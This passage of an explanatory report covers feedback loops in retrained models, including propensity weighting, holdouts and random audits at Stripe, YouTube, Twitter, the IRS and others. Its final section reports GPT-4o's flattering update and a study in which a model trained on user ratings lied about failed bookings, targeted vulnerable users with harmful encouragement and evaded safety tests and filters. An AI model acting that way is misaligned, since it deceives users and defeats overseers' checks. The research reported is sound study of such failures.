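Suppose the site also shows article C to one visitor in 10,000. In a log of 1,000 visits, C will probably not appear, and its estimated click rate will be zero. If it does appear once and the visitor clicks, that click counts as 10,000 clicks in 1,000 visits, so the estimate is 1,000%. The average estimate over many such logs would be correct, but the site has only one log.

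For an option with click rate $\mu$ and a constant propensity $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu/p-\mu^2}{N}}$$

If the true rate is 40%, reducing the standard error to two percentage points takes about 9,600 visits at a propensity of 0.1 and 10 million at 0.0001.

The usual remedy is clipping, which limits how much any single case can count. An analyst might cap every weight at 20, so the click on C adds two percentage points to the estimate instead of 1,000. This makes the estimate more stable but biased, because C's clicks now count for too little.

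Bottou and colleagues drop the cases with extreme weights and then work out how wrong the result could be. Suppose a new rule would show C to a fifth of visitors, and the analyst drops all the data on C. The full set of weights should average one, but the remaining weights average about 0.8, so the log has no usable evidence on a fifth of the rule's decisions. Since the click rate for that fifth must lie between 0% and 100%, the true overall rate could be up to 20 percentage points above the estimate. Showing C more often would narrow this range, while more data of the same kind would help little.

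They recommend choosing the rule with the best guaranteed result, meaning the low end of its range. This cautious approach is the opposite of an upper-confidence-bound bandit, which favours options that might turn out well. But it also steers the next model away from anything the log covers poorly, so they separately require a minimum amount of exploration.

Doubly robust estimation uses a model to predict the outcome of every decision, and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. It is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are correct. Suppose the model predicts a 30% click rate for C. If C never appears in the log, the estimate is 30% instead of zero. If C appears once and gets a click, the prediction was 70 percentage points too low, and weighting that error raises the estimate to 730%. Good predictions therefore reduce the problem of tiny propensities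 but don't solve it. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a different correction that minimises the variance, and reports smaller errors than doubly robust estimation in simulated recommendation tasks.

### Options with no chance at all

None of these methods works for a decision the system never makes. If the propensity is zero, the log contains no cases to weight. A doubly robust estimate is then just the model's prediction, like a lender's predictions about applicants it refused.

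Recording probabilities alone cannot repair a feedback loop. If a lender uses a fixed cut-off, every approved applicant had a probability of approval of one, so weighting by those probabilities changes nothing. Random approvals help only with the groups they include, so a lender that excluded recent immigrants from random approval would still learn nothing about them.

A system can lose this coverage when it starts using a model. Agarwal and colleagues describe how Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, used to wait ten minutes for an unresponsive machine to recover. Its records therefore showed what would have happened with any shorter wait, and the researchers estimated that a model could cut wasted time by 19%. But if a model ends the wait after two minutes, the records no longer show whether the machine would have recovered after three. Azure then needs some random variation in waiting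 times to evaluate other rules.

### Better evaluation at Bing and Stripe

Bottou and colleagues tested weighting on the ads above Bing's search results. An ad appeared there only if its score cleared a minimum. For five weeks, they multiplied the minimum for each page view by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and collected data on 22 million pages. They then reweighted the data to estimate the number of ads, the number of clicks and the revenue per page under higher or lower minimums.

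Many different multipliers produce the same page, so the researchers could base the weights on the probability of the ads the user saw instead of the probability of the exact multiplier. This brought the weights closer to one and made the estimates more precise.

To check the estimates, the researchers lowered the minimum by about 18% for a separate group of page views, and the measured results closely matched. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads per page but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. This is strong evidence that weighting improved evaluation. The test didn't show how users and advertisers would react to a lasting change, and it didn't involve retraining Bing's model of which ads people click.

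Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes how Stripe, which processes online payments, blocked payments that its fraud model scored above 50 out of 100. When Stripe later trained a new model in the same way, it did much worse, both in tests and in use. Stripe learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, which can't happen if the payment was blocked. The new model had therefore trained without the frauds that the old one had caught.

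This is a rare account of a deployed model getting worse because of its predecessor's decisions, and it supports the first three links. Manapat says that changes in criminals' behaviour cannot explain such a large decline, but gives no figures and no control that would rule out this explanation.

Stripe began letting through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and counting each one 20 times. Manapat illustrates this with invented numbers. The model flags 100,000 of a million payments, Stripe lets 5,000 of those through, and 4,000 are fraudulent. Counting each fraud 20 times gives an estimate of 80,000 frauds among the flagged payments. Another 10,000 frauds are among the payments the model didn't flag, so it catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Without the random sample, Stripe would know only about the 10,000 it had missed.

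To limit the cost, Stripe let through more payments with scores just above 50, where it had the most to learn, and very few with scores near 100. Those rare approvals made its estimates unstable, because a payment with a one in 10,000 chance of approval counted as 10,000 payments. One such payment visibly moved the company's figures for the previous 90 days. A criminal may try the same card ten times in a row, and those attempts are not independent evidence. Manapat therefore advises randomising whole checkout sessions instead of single payments.

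The weighting let Stripe measure how well its model worked in use. Stripe also trained new models on the weighted data, but Manapat does not report how much they improved or whether the improvement lasted over several retrainings.

### Errors in the log

Weighting also fails if the log is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues built the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that explores, records the probability of each choice and retrains automatically, partly because they had seen so many logging errors. They deliberately introduced errors into a day's training data from MSN, Microsoft's news site, and compared each model's estimated performance on the faulty data with its performance on later, correct data.

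| Error | Factor by which the two estimates differed |
|---|---|
| Changes to browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Early arrival of clicks on the two most popular articles | 1.3 |
| Loss of users' demographic data | 2.4 |
| Editors' overrides of 10% of choices, logged with the original probability | 3.0 |
| Inclusion of the chosen article among the features | 8.7 |

With correct data, the two estimates differed by at most 5%. The error with editors' choices is easy to make in any organisation where people can overrule a model. When someone does, the log pairs that person's decision with the probability of the model's decision. The Decision Service avoids this by recording the features, the choice and its probability at the moment it decides, and adding the outcome later. It also waits the same length of time for every outcome, so that articles with quick clicks don't gain an advantage.

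### Better models at YouTube, MSN and Pinterest

YouTube could not record the probability of each recommendation because its data came from many recommenders, some of which always made the same choice for a given user. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to estimate how likely this mix of recommenders was to recommend each video to each user. They used those estimates to weight the training data for a model that selects candidate videos from a catalogue of millions.

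Data logged under several fixed rules can be treated as if the choices had been random. If one recommender always picks a cooking video for a certain kind of user and another always picks a football video, the log covers both videos for that kind of user. This works only if, among users with the same recorded features, the choice of recommender was unrelated to how they would react. It doesn't help with a video that no recommender picks.

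In a live test, the share of nominations from outside the most frequently nominated videos was nearly three times as large for the weighted model as for the unweighted one. This is good evidence for the third link, since it suggests that the unweighted model had been copying its predecessors' most frequent choices. It is less clear that users benefited, because they watched 0.53% more videos but their total viewing time did not change detectably.

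A further correction, which accounted for YouTube recommending several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. When Chen and colleagues raised the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%, probably because the model learned too much from a few lucky recommendations.

YouTube also tested the value of exploratory data before it introduced the weights. It trained two models on equal amounts of data, most of it shared, but only one model's data included records from the 5% of users who received partly random recommendations. Viewing time was 0.07% higher among users of that model, a tiny gain, though the amount of exploration was also very small.

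More recent work still relies on estimated probabilities. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method to sequences of recommendations by multiplying their weights. When the weights are large, the product grows quickly, so five weights of 3 multiply to 243.

The Decision Service chose the top story on MSN, picking at random a third of the time. In a two-week test, it raised the click rate by more than 25% in one part of the homepage and by 5.3% in another, compared with the editors' ordering. Earlier machine-learning systems had failed to beat the editors. The new system combined exploration, weighting and very frequent retraining, and the test did not separate their effects.

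Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a simpler design, in which it knows every propensity. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that decides when to look for shopping results to include among related images. For a small share of traffic, Pinterest makes this decision at random with equal probability, and the model trains on two weeks of that data. Every propensity is 0.5, so every weight is 2 and no case counts more than another.

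The randomised data accurately forecast how often the model would look for shopping results in use. At one setting, Hou and colleagues predicted a 78.5% reduction, and the live reduction was 77.4%. Forecasts were less precise for clicks, and showed only the general trend for measures of whole sessions. Estimates of the difference that shopping results made to each user were too noisy to rely on, so the production model uses the predicted outcome with shopping results and does not subtract the predicted outcome without them.

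In the best live test, the model cut searches for shopping results by about 40%. Users saved 1.1% more images in the related-images section, with no detectable loss of shopping activity. The model clearly improved on the previous system, but Hou and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained on ordinary logs, so it is unknown how much the randomised data contributed.

It is also unclear how much the doubly robust method helped. Pinterest drops any case whose correction exceeds 0.01, and with a propensity of 0.5 the correction is twice the prediction error. Taken literally, this rule would drop nearly every case in which a rare event, such as a purchase-related click, occurred. Either the published threshold is wrong or the corrections did very little.

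### What happens over several retrainings

None of these deployments compared weighted with unweighted training over several rounds. A simulation by Chen and colleagues helps to show what such a comparison might find. It has ten items with rewards from 1 to 10, and the initial log favours the worst ones. If $\beta_i$ is an item's share of the log and $r_i$ its reward, a model trained without weights chooses the item with probability

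$$\pi_i = \frac{r_i\,\beta_i}{\sum_j r_j\,\beta_j}$$

The best item makes up only 1/55 of the log, so the model chooses it 4.5% of the time, no more often than the worst item. When the logged data is weighted using the recorded probabilities, the model learns to choose the best item every time.

Chen and colleagues stop after one round, but the formula also gives the results of later rounds. If each new log comes from the latest model's random choices, the unweighted model chooses the best item 46% of the time after ten rounds and keeps improving. In this simple case, retraining corrects the error even without weighting, though weighting makes the correction faster. But if the system always shows the item that its model rates highest, then after the first round it shows only one of the two middling items (rewards of 5 and 6). The next log contains only that item, so no weighting can bring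 the best item back.

The longest live record of retraining with weights comes from MSN, where the Decision Service updated its model every five minutes. Its daily advantage over the editors stayed between 18% and 55% over the two-week test. This suggests that no harmful drift built up in that time, but the test doesn't show that weighting prevented drift, because there was no unweighted version for comparison.

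A frozen-model control would not have shown whether a news site had a feedback loop. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model trained on one day's data got 73% of a fresh model's click rate the next day and 46% the day after. Because the news had changed, the frozen model would have done much worse with or without a feedback loop.

After launch at Pinterest, the model searched for shopping results slightly less often from month to month. Hou and colleagues saw no significant change in users' engagement and no harm, but they did not analyse the cause of the drift, and they left the study of feedback loops to future work.

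They do suggest one way a loop could arise. If the model relies on a user's recent shopping activity, showing fewer shopping results leads to less activity, which makes the model show even fewer. This would be a feature loop, and it could run without retraining. At the same setting, models trained in February and October 2025 would have looked for shopping results at rates within about 2.5 percentage points of each other, so retraining may not have caused the drift. Weighting the training data would not stop such a loop, because the change is in the users' recorded histories.

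## What do holdout populations and random audits achieve?

An organisation has to set some cases aside to measure what would have happened if a system had never existed, or if its developers had stopped retraining it. Weighting can't measure this because it only corrects data that the system has already collected.

An organisation can use a holdout population to measure the model's whole effect and a frozen-model control to isolate the effect of retraining. It can also audit cases at random, including ones the model would have ignored, and use the results to test or train the model.

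A holdout can help detect a feedback loop without weakening it, because the loop depends on which data developers use to train the next model. The plan to leave some patients unscored would break the loop only because developers would train the next version on data from those patients alone.

A difference between the holdout and everyone else shows only that the model's decisions change what people do or see. A better warning sign of self-reinforcing feedback would be predictions that get worse for the holdout with each retraining but stay accurate for everyone else.

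### Twitter's chronological timeline

Until 2016, Twitter showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. When it began to rank this timeline with machine learning, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old version. The holdout was still running in 2020, with nearly two million daily active accounts.

Twitter trained its ranking models only on data from users outside the holdout, according to Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. Engineers did test the models' predictions on holdout users, and the results informed decisions about new features, so the holdout could still influence the system through its engineers.

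Huszár and colleagues used the holdout to study posts by 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. They compared the holdout with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of ranked users who saw the posts}}{\text{share of holdout users who saw the posts}} - 1$$

An amplification of 0% means ranking made no difference, and 100% means it doubled the audience. Ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one in six of the seven countries, and there was no clear difference in the seventh, Germany. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

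For individual politicians, though, amplification had no detectable connection with party. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose two members of a party each have 100 viewers, with no overlap, and ranking gives each 100 more. The party's audience grows from 200 to 300 if both gain the same new viewers, and to 400 if they gain different ones.

These figures do not establish a data feedback loop. They describe one period, after four years of retraining, and a model that Twitter trained in 2016 and never retrained might have favoured the same parties. Tracking amplification year by year would not establish a loop either, because Twitter used differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the treatment kept changing.

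Later studies compared ranked and chronological timelines for the same people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used data from February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, and again found that right-leaning accounts gained most from ranking. Musk's account gained disproportionately. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) also found that ranking amplified Musk's account more than any other. Comparing the two timelines requires no holdout, but a chronological timeline depends on whom a person follows, and years of seeing ranked posts may have influenced those choices.

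### How a holdout becomes contaminated

The ranking model always influenced what Twitter's holdout group saw. Its members saw reposts from people they followed, most of whom had ranked timelines. They also received algorithmic search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow.

Suppose 10% of users would see a senator's post if Twitter ranked nobody's timeline. Ranking raises this to 30% among ranked users. Some of them repost it, which raises the share in the holdout to 15%. The measured amplification is then 30/15 − 1, or 100%, but the true figure is 30/10 − 1, or 200%. Huszár and colleagues also expect their figures to be too low.

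Contamination can also hide a growing feedback loop. If the post later reached 60% of ranked users through ranking and 30% of the holdout through reposts, the measured amplification would still be 100%. Training on the holdout's data would not fully solve the problem either, because its members would be reacting to posts that the model had helped to spread.

Twitter could have reduced the leakage by assigning whole communities of connected users to the holdout. But the comparison would have been less precise because communities differ from one another, and some leakage would have remained because few communities on a global network are closed.

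### Tax returns chosen at random

Contamination is less of a problem for random tax audits, because ranking one person's return doesn't change what another person owes. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs these audits through its National Research Program, which draws returns at random within groups of taxpayers and weights the results to represent the whole population. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) explains that this avoids the selection bias of audits that the IRS targets by risk.

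In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared 71,878 random audits from 2010–14, about 14,400 a year, with 780,627 ordinary audits of 2014 returns. The IRS had selected the ordinary audits by rules, risk scores or its examiners' judgement.

Random audits are also more thorough than ordinary ones. A random audit checks nearly every line of the return, whereas in about 70% of all audits the IRS sends a letter requesting evidence on a few items, such as whether a child lives with the taxpayer. Ordinary audits therefore give the IRS labels only for the taxpayers it picked, and mostly for the items it questioned. A model trained on those labels alone would learn little about errors in items the IRS didn't question.

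The main drawback of random audits is that their thoroughness takes time examiners could have spent on returns that looked suspicious. Partly for this reason, random audits make up only about 2% of all audits.

Ordinary audit records were enough to estimate the racial disparity in IRS audits. The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues inferred it from names and neighbourhoods, and checked the method against voter records in North Carolina. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers.

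The random audits helped to explain why. Because the researchers knew what those taxpayers really owed, they could simulate a perfect selector, which SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, calls an "oracle". Among people claiming the credit, it chose Black claimants less often than others when it selected for the largest total underpayment, but more often when it selected only for overclaimed credits, as the IRS's main programme for these claimants does.

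The reason is that the largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit. These people were disproportionately not Black. A selector that counts only overclaimed credits leaves out the rest of what they owe.

A large part of the disparity therefore came from the choice of target, which would skew audits even if the IRS never retrained its model. Elzayn and colleagues also found signs that the prediction model widened the gap beyond what the target explained. It is unclear whether a data feedback loop contributed, because the IRS keeps the details of its selection methods confidential. The IRS commissioner later confirmed the racial disparity and promised changes, according to the policy organisation CSSP.

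Random audits weaken a feedback loop only if the agency trains its model on them. They would make up only 2% of the training data, so adding them without extra weight would barely affect the model. The weights have to be large because each random audit represents about 10,000 returns on average (148 million returns and 14,400 random audits a year). *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), written in collaboration with the IRS, proposes a method that chooses audits both to recover tax and to estimate noncompliance across the population, which would reduce the need for a separate random sample.

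### Dutch students and Swedish parents

Random checks in two European agencies exposed problems that the results of targeted checks had hidden. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023, it scored these students' risk of misusing the grant by their age, their type of education and how far they lived from their parents. Staff used the scores to help choose whom to visit at home.

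The visits seemed very effective. They found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014, while a random sample that year found it in only 14 of 387 students, or 3.6%. But this success rate belongs to the whole process, including the choices staff made, and doesn't show that each part of the score was useful. The score gave younger students more risk points. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), whose title means "preventing bias", lists misuse by age in two random samples, which can be grouped as follows:

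| Age | Misuse in 2014 | Misuse in 2017 (vocational students only) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 21 | 1 of 139 (0.7%) | 7 of 129 (5.4%) |
| 21 and over | 13 of 248 (5.2%) | 4 of 164 (2.4%) |

Younger students misused the grant less often in the first sample and more often in the second. Algorithm Audit concluded that the samples did not justify using age or education, though it added that a larger sample might. The education minister went further and called these criteria unsuitable for predicting misuse in an autumn 2024 letter to parliament (Ministerie van OCW, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*). That is a strong conclusion to draw from 25 cases of misuse, but DUO had no good evidence for the criteria either.

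The score led DUO to label students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff were then six times as likely to select them for a visit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which covers more than 250,000 students, also found disparities between these groups. The minister decided to reverse penalties for an expected 10,000 students, and DUO now randomly selects which students to check.

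DUO's score was a fixed set of rules that never learned from the visits, so this was not a data feedback loop, but it does show how random data can go unused. DUO had the first sample in 2014, but the ministry admits that nobody properly evaluated or corrected the selection process. The analysis of the samples was published ten years later.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefits for time off with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analysed 1,047 random investigations and 5,082 that the model had selected in 2017. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often.

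This would have been hard to see from the cases the model selected. Among those, investigators found mistakes only 1.08 times as often for men as for women. But because the model selected many more women, the agency would have recorded about 1.4 times as many mistakes per female applicant as per male applicant. A new model that treated every uninvestigated claim as correct would then have learned to predict more mistakes for women.

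It is not known whether this happened, because the agency refused to disclose whether it trains its models on random samples. The agency did not dispute the analysis, but argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator makes the final decision. A later review by Sweden's national audit office (Riksrevisionen, 2026) included this agency and reported indications of ethnic discrimination in decisions at several state agencies.

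### How large a random sample has to be

The Dutch samples were too small to detect anything but a very large change. Suppose an agency draws one random sample this year and another next year, to find out whether misuse is rising among people its model never selects. If the true rate goes from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each sample needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

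people. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the agency an 80% chance of noticing a real change. With a starting rate of 3.6% and a rise to 5.4%, the numerator is 7.84 × 0.0858 = 0.673 and the denominator is 0.018² = 0.000324, so each sample needs about 2,100 people.

| Starting rate | To detect a 25% rise | To detect a 50% rise | To detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
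| 20% | 1,100 | 290 | 80 |
| 3.6% | 7,500 | 2,100 | 610 |
| 0.36% | 78,000 | 21,700 | 6,500 |

With two samples of 387, the agency could reliably detect a rise from 3.6% only if the rate reached about 8.4%. When an outcome is ten times rarer, the agency needs roughly ten times as many checks to detect the same relative change.

Small groups are harder to measure with a simple random sample because it includes few of their members. Only 15 of the 387 Dutch students in the 2014 sample were on the most basic vocational courses. To include 2,100 such students, a simple random sample would need about 54,000 people, a fifth of everyone receiving the grant. Sampling more heavily within small groups, as the IRS can, avoids most of this extra sampling. Pooling several years of audits, as Elzayn and colleagues did with five, also helps, but it can hide changes within those years.

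Checking a model's prediction takes fewer cases than comparing samples from two years. If the model predicts that 3.6% of low-risk students broke the rules and the true rate is 5.4%, one sample of about 950 would probably reveal the error. But inspectors would visit the homes of about 900 students who had done nothing wrong.

### A retrained model against a frozen one

A test in a real business, with a frozen model as the control, suggests that learning from its own results can help a model. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes the test, run at a Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars. A model ranks potential customers by how likely they are to buy, using their details and transcripts of their conversations with sales staff. Each day, the company gives the top 10,000 to its sales specialists for prompt follow-up.

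From 26 December 2025 to 4 June 2026, the company randomly split 280 specialists in two provinces into equal groups. One group used a model that Zhang had trained once, on data from July to September 2025. The other group's model started out the same but was updated every month based on which of its leads had bought a car within 30 days.

| Sales with the retrained model, relative to the frozen one | Province A | Province B |
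|---|---|---|
| December (from the 26th) | −7.9% | −0.9% |
| January | −3.4% | +12.5% |
| February | −0.4% | −2.0% |
| March | +13.9% | +2.5% |
| April | +0.4% | +11.1% |
| May | +11.8% | +15.0% |
| June (to the 4th) | +7.0% | +15.4% |
| Whole test | +4.7% | +8.7% |

The early figures don't support Zhang's interpretation of the widening gap as evidence that the loop's benefits compound. Each update had to wait 30 days for results, so by Zhang's description of the method, the two models were identical until late January. The retrained model's lead in Province B that month must therefore have been mostly luck, as was some of its early deficit in Province A. Excluding December and January, sales were 6.9% higher with the retrained model in Province A and 8.6% higher in Province B.

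The evidence is stronger for Province B, whose difference of 212 is about three standard errors from zero. Province A's overall difference of 96 could easily be chance, despite Zhang's reported p-value of 0.047, because random variation in the number of sales gives it a standard error of about 65.

The groups also differed in more than retraining, because Zhang gave the retrained model a new objective that rewards it for placing buyers near the top of the list and for finding people who buy quickly. In a test on recorded data, 6.37% of the frozen model's top 10,000 leads bought a car. Retraining on newer data with the old objective raised this to 6.61%, while the full system reached 7.56%. By that measure, the new data alone accounted for a fifth of the improvement.

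The recorded data give further reason to doubt compounding. Zhang reports the same 7.56% after one round of retraining and after four, so the extra rounds apparently added nothing. The live gains could also come from keeping the model up to date with the market, since Chinese New Year promotions alone can change the number of leads by 40–60%. A third group, using a model retrained on recent leads chosen at random for specialists to follow up, would separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of data that the model had selected.

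Zhang acknowledges that a sale depends partly on how hard the specialist tries, so the data reflect both the customer's interest and the attention they received. If the model ranks some willing buyers too low, specialists give them less attention, they buy less often, and the data used to train the next model make them look like poor prospects. Total sales would not reveal this, because they could keep rising while the company neglected a whole group of customers.

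The new objective may make this worse. It multiplies the reward for each sale by

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(\text{rank}+1)}$$

so a buyer the model ranked first counts fully and a buyer it ranked 10,000th counts for only 0.075. Inverse propensity weighting does roughly the opposite, giving the most weight to successes that the system was least likely to select. Zhang's method does include a second term that counts all sales equally, which limits the effect, and leaves exploration to future work.

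Sales figures would also leave out cancelled orders, customers who felt pressured, and buyers who regretted a hurried decision, which the bonus for quick sales might encourage. The company could track cancellations and complaints in both groups. To find the overlooked buyers, its specialists would have to follow up a random sample of low-ranked leads as diligently as the top-ranked ones.

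## Do such loops occur when language models are retrained?

A language model's output can reach its successor through several kinds of training data, whereas the car maker's model learned only from whether a customer bought a car. Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

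Earlier models can influence all of these stages. People publish AI-written text on the web, where developers collect it. Developers use existing models to write example answers, remove poor ones and score new ones. Users rate a chatbot's answers, and programmers keep or undo the code that an AI assistant writes for them. The evidence for the four links differs between these routes:

| Route | The output changes the record | The record enters training | The retrained model behaves differently because of it | The change persists or grows against a control |
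|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings of answers | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only in simulations |
| Programmers' responses to code | Yes | Yes | Yes, by one company's account | No published control |
| Answers that models write or grade | Yes | Yes | Probably | It grew over several versions, but without a control |
| AI-written text on the web | Yes | Very likely, in unknown amounts | Only in experiments | Only in experiments |

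### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

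OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes the ratings probably made the shift toward flattery larger, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

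OpenAI's tests missed the model's flattery for two reasons. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, since it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training. If users rate flattering answers higher, a more flattering model will score well in both. A lender that tests its scorecard only on approved borrowers makes a similar mistake.

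The first link holds by design, because users can rate only the answers they receive. OpenAI confirms the second. The third is only likely, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report results for a version trained without the thumbs ratings.

Even if the ratings caused the flattery, a poor objective could explain the episode without a loop. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained once on their ratings of answers would learn to flatter, whatever the source of those answers. The health-care algorithm that used past costs as a stand-in for medical need had the same kind of fault. A loop would add to the problem only if the model's flattery produced new ratings that made the next version flatter more. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the episode provides no evidence about the effect of a second round of training.

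### Repeated training on approval

An invented example separates the effect of the objective from the effect of the loop. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 5% of its answers. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the flattering answers and 40% of the others, and the developer trains the next model to imitate the approved answers. Flattering answers make up 7.3% of this training data, so the next model flatters the user in 7.3% of its answers.

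If every later model also trains on the original ratings, flattery stays at 7.3% of answers. But if each model trains on ratings of its predecessor's answers, the ratio of flattering answers to others grows by half in every round. Flattery reaches 29% after five rounds and 75% after ten. The approval rate, which the company uses to measure success, rises steadily over those ten rounds, from 41% to 55%.

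In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic version of this process. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. Williams and colleagues retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

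Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining and became more extreme. In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The retrained model claimed the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

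Not everyone in therapy would probably reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran another version in which only 2% of users rewarded it. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model learned to target them even without such descriptions.

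Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the retrained model scored the same as the original. The tests did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour, which would explain the matching scores. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the retrained model then learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

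All four links hold in this simulation, which uses the frozen original model as a comparison. But the simulation has no comparison model trained for just as long on ratings of the original model's answers. In the flattering chatbot example, that comparison would separate the 7.3% from the 75%. Without it, we can't tell how much of the harm came from the loop and how much came simply from rewarding approval.

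The simulated users are the other weak point. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic, because users in it have good experiences after taking harmful advice. They argue that the model could still learn the harmful behaviour if only a small minority of real users responded this way, and the 2% result supports this. Later models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The GPT-4o episode, several months after the paper, suggests that real ratings can also favour agreeable answers, but it isn't evidence that a deployed model learned to target vulnerable people.

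### Users who choose a chatbot by its politics

User ratings could also make chatbots diverge if people with different politics choose different ones. Each model would learn from its own users, and the growing differences would attract still more distinct audiences. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) call this a "centrifugal alignment spiral" in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, it combines a sampling loop with an ML model loop.

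The evidence from real people comes from a companion experiment that the same team reported separately. 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems, then chose a system for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in the paid one.

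Participants returned to the system they had previously preferred 71% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The paper's figures imply that they did so 77% of the time when they saw the systems' names and 65% when they saw neutral labels, so brand loyalty explains only part of this. The experiment supports the claim that politics influences which existing model people choose, but none of the models was learning from the participants' choices.

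Törnberg and colleagues studied that learning with artificial feedback. They trained two copies of the same model on preferences derived from opinion surveys, one copy with an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other with the reverse. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly.

The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy trained mainly on Democratic preferences gave the more Democratic answers on average. With gentler training, Qwen's copies differed on only 3% of questions and Mistral's on 4%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how strongly developers train on feedback.

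Two copies trained on the same audience would also differ somewhat by chance. The main experiment did not include such a pair, but a smaller test did, using one run of a half-billion-parameter model. Its copies differed on 3.8% of questions when both learned from the general population and on 31.9% when they learned from opposing audiences. Chance therefore probably explains little of the difference between copies trained on opposing audiences.

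The spiral itself appears only in a simulation, with 5,000 artificial users and four models over 100 rounds. A model's political position $z$ runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and changes by the rule

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(\bar f_t - z_t) - \lambda z_t$$

where $\bar f_t$ is the average opinion of the model's current users, $\eta$ the strength of its response to them, and $\lambda$ a pull back towards the centre. Users tend to choose models close to their own views, and a parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

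In the main runs, small initial differences between the models grew. These differences largely disappeared when Törnberg and colleagues let users choose freely but shuffled the feedback randomly among the models. This control is well designed because it keeps the users' choices and removes only the connection between each model and its own audience.

Whether the differences grow depends on $\alpha$. The average simulated user is about 0.41 from the political centre, and for small differences the equations imply growth only if

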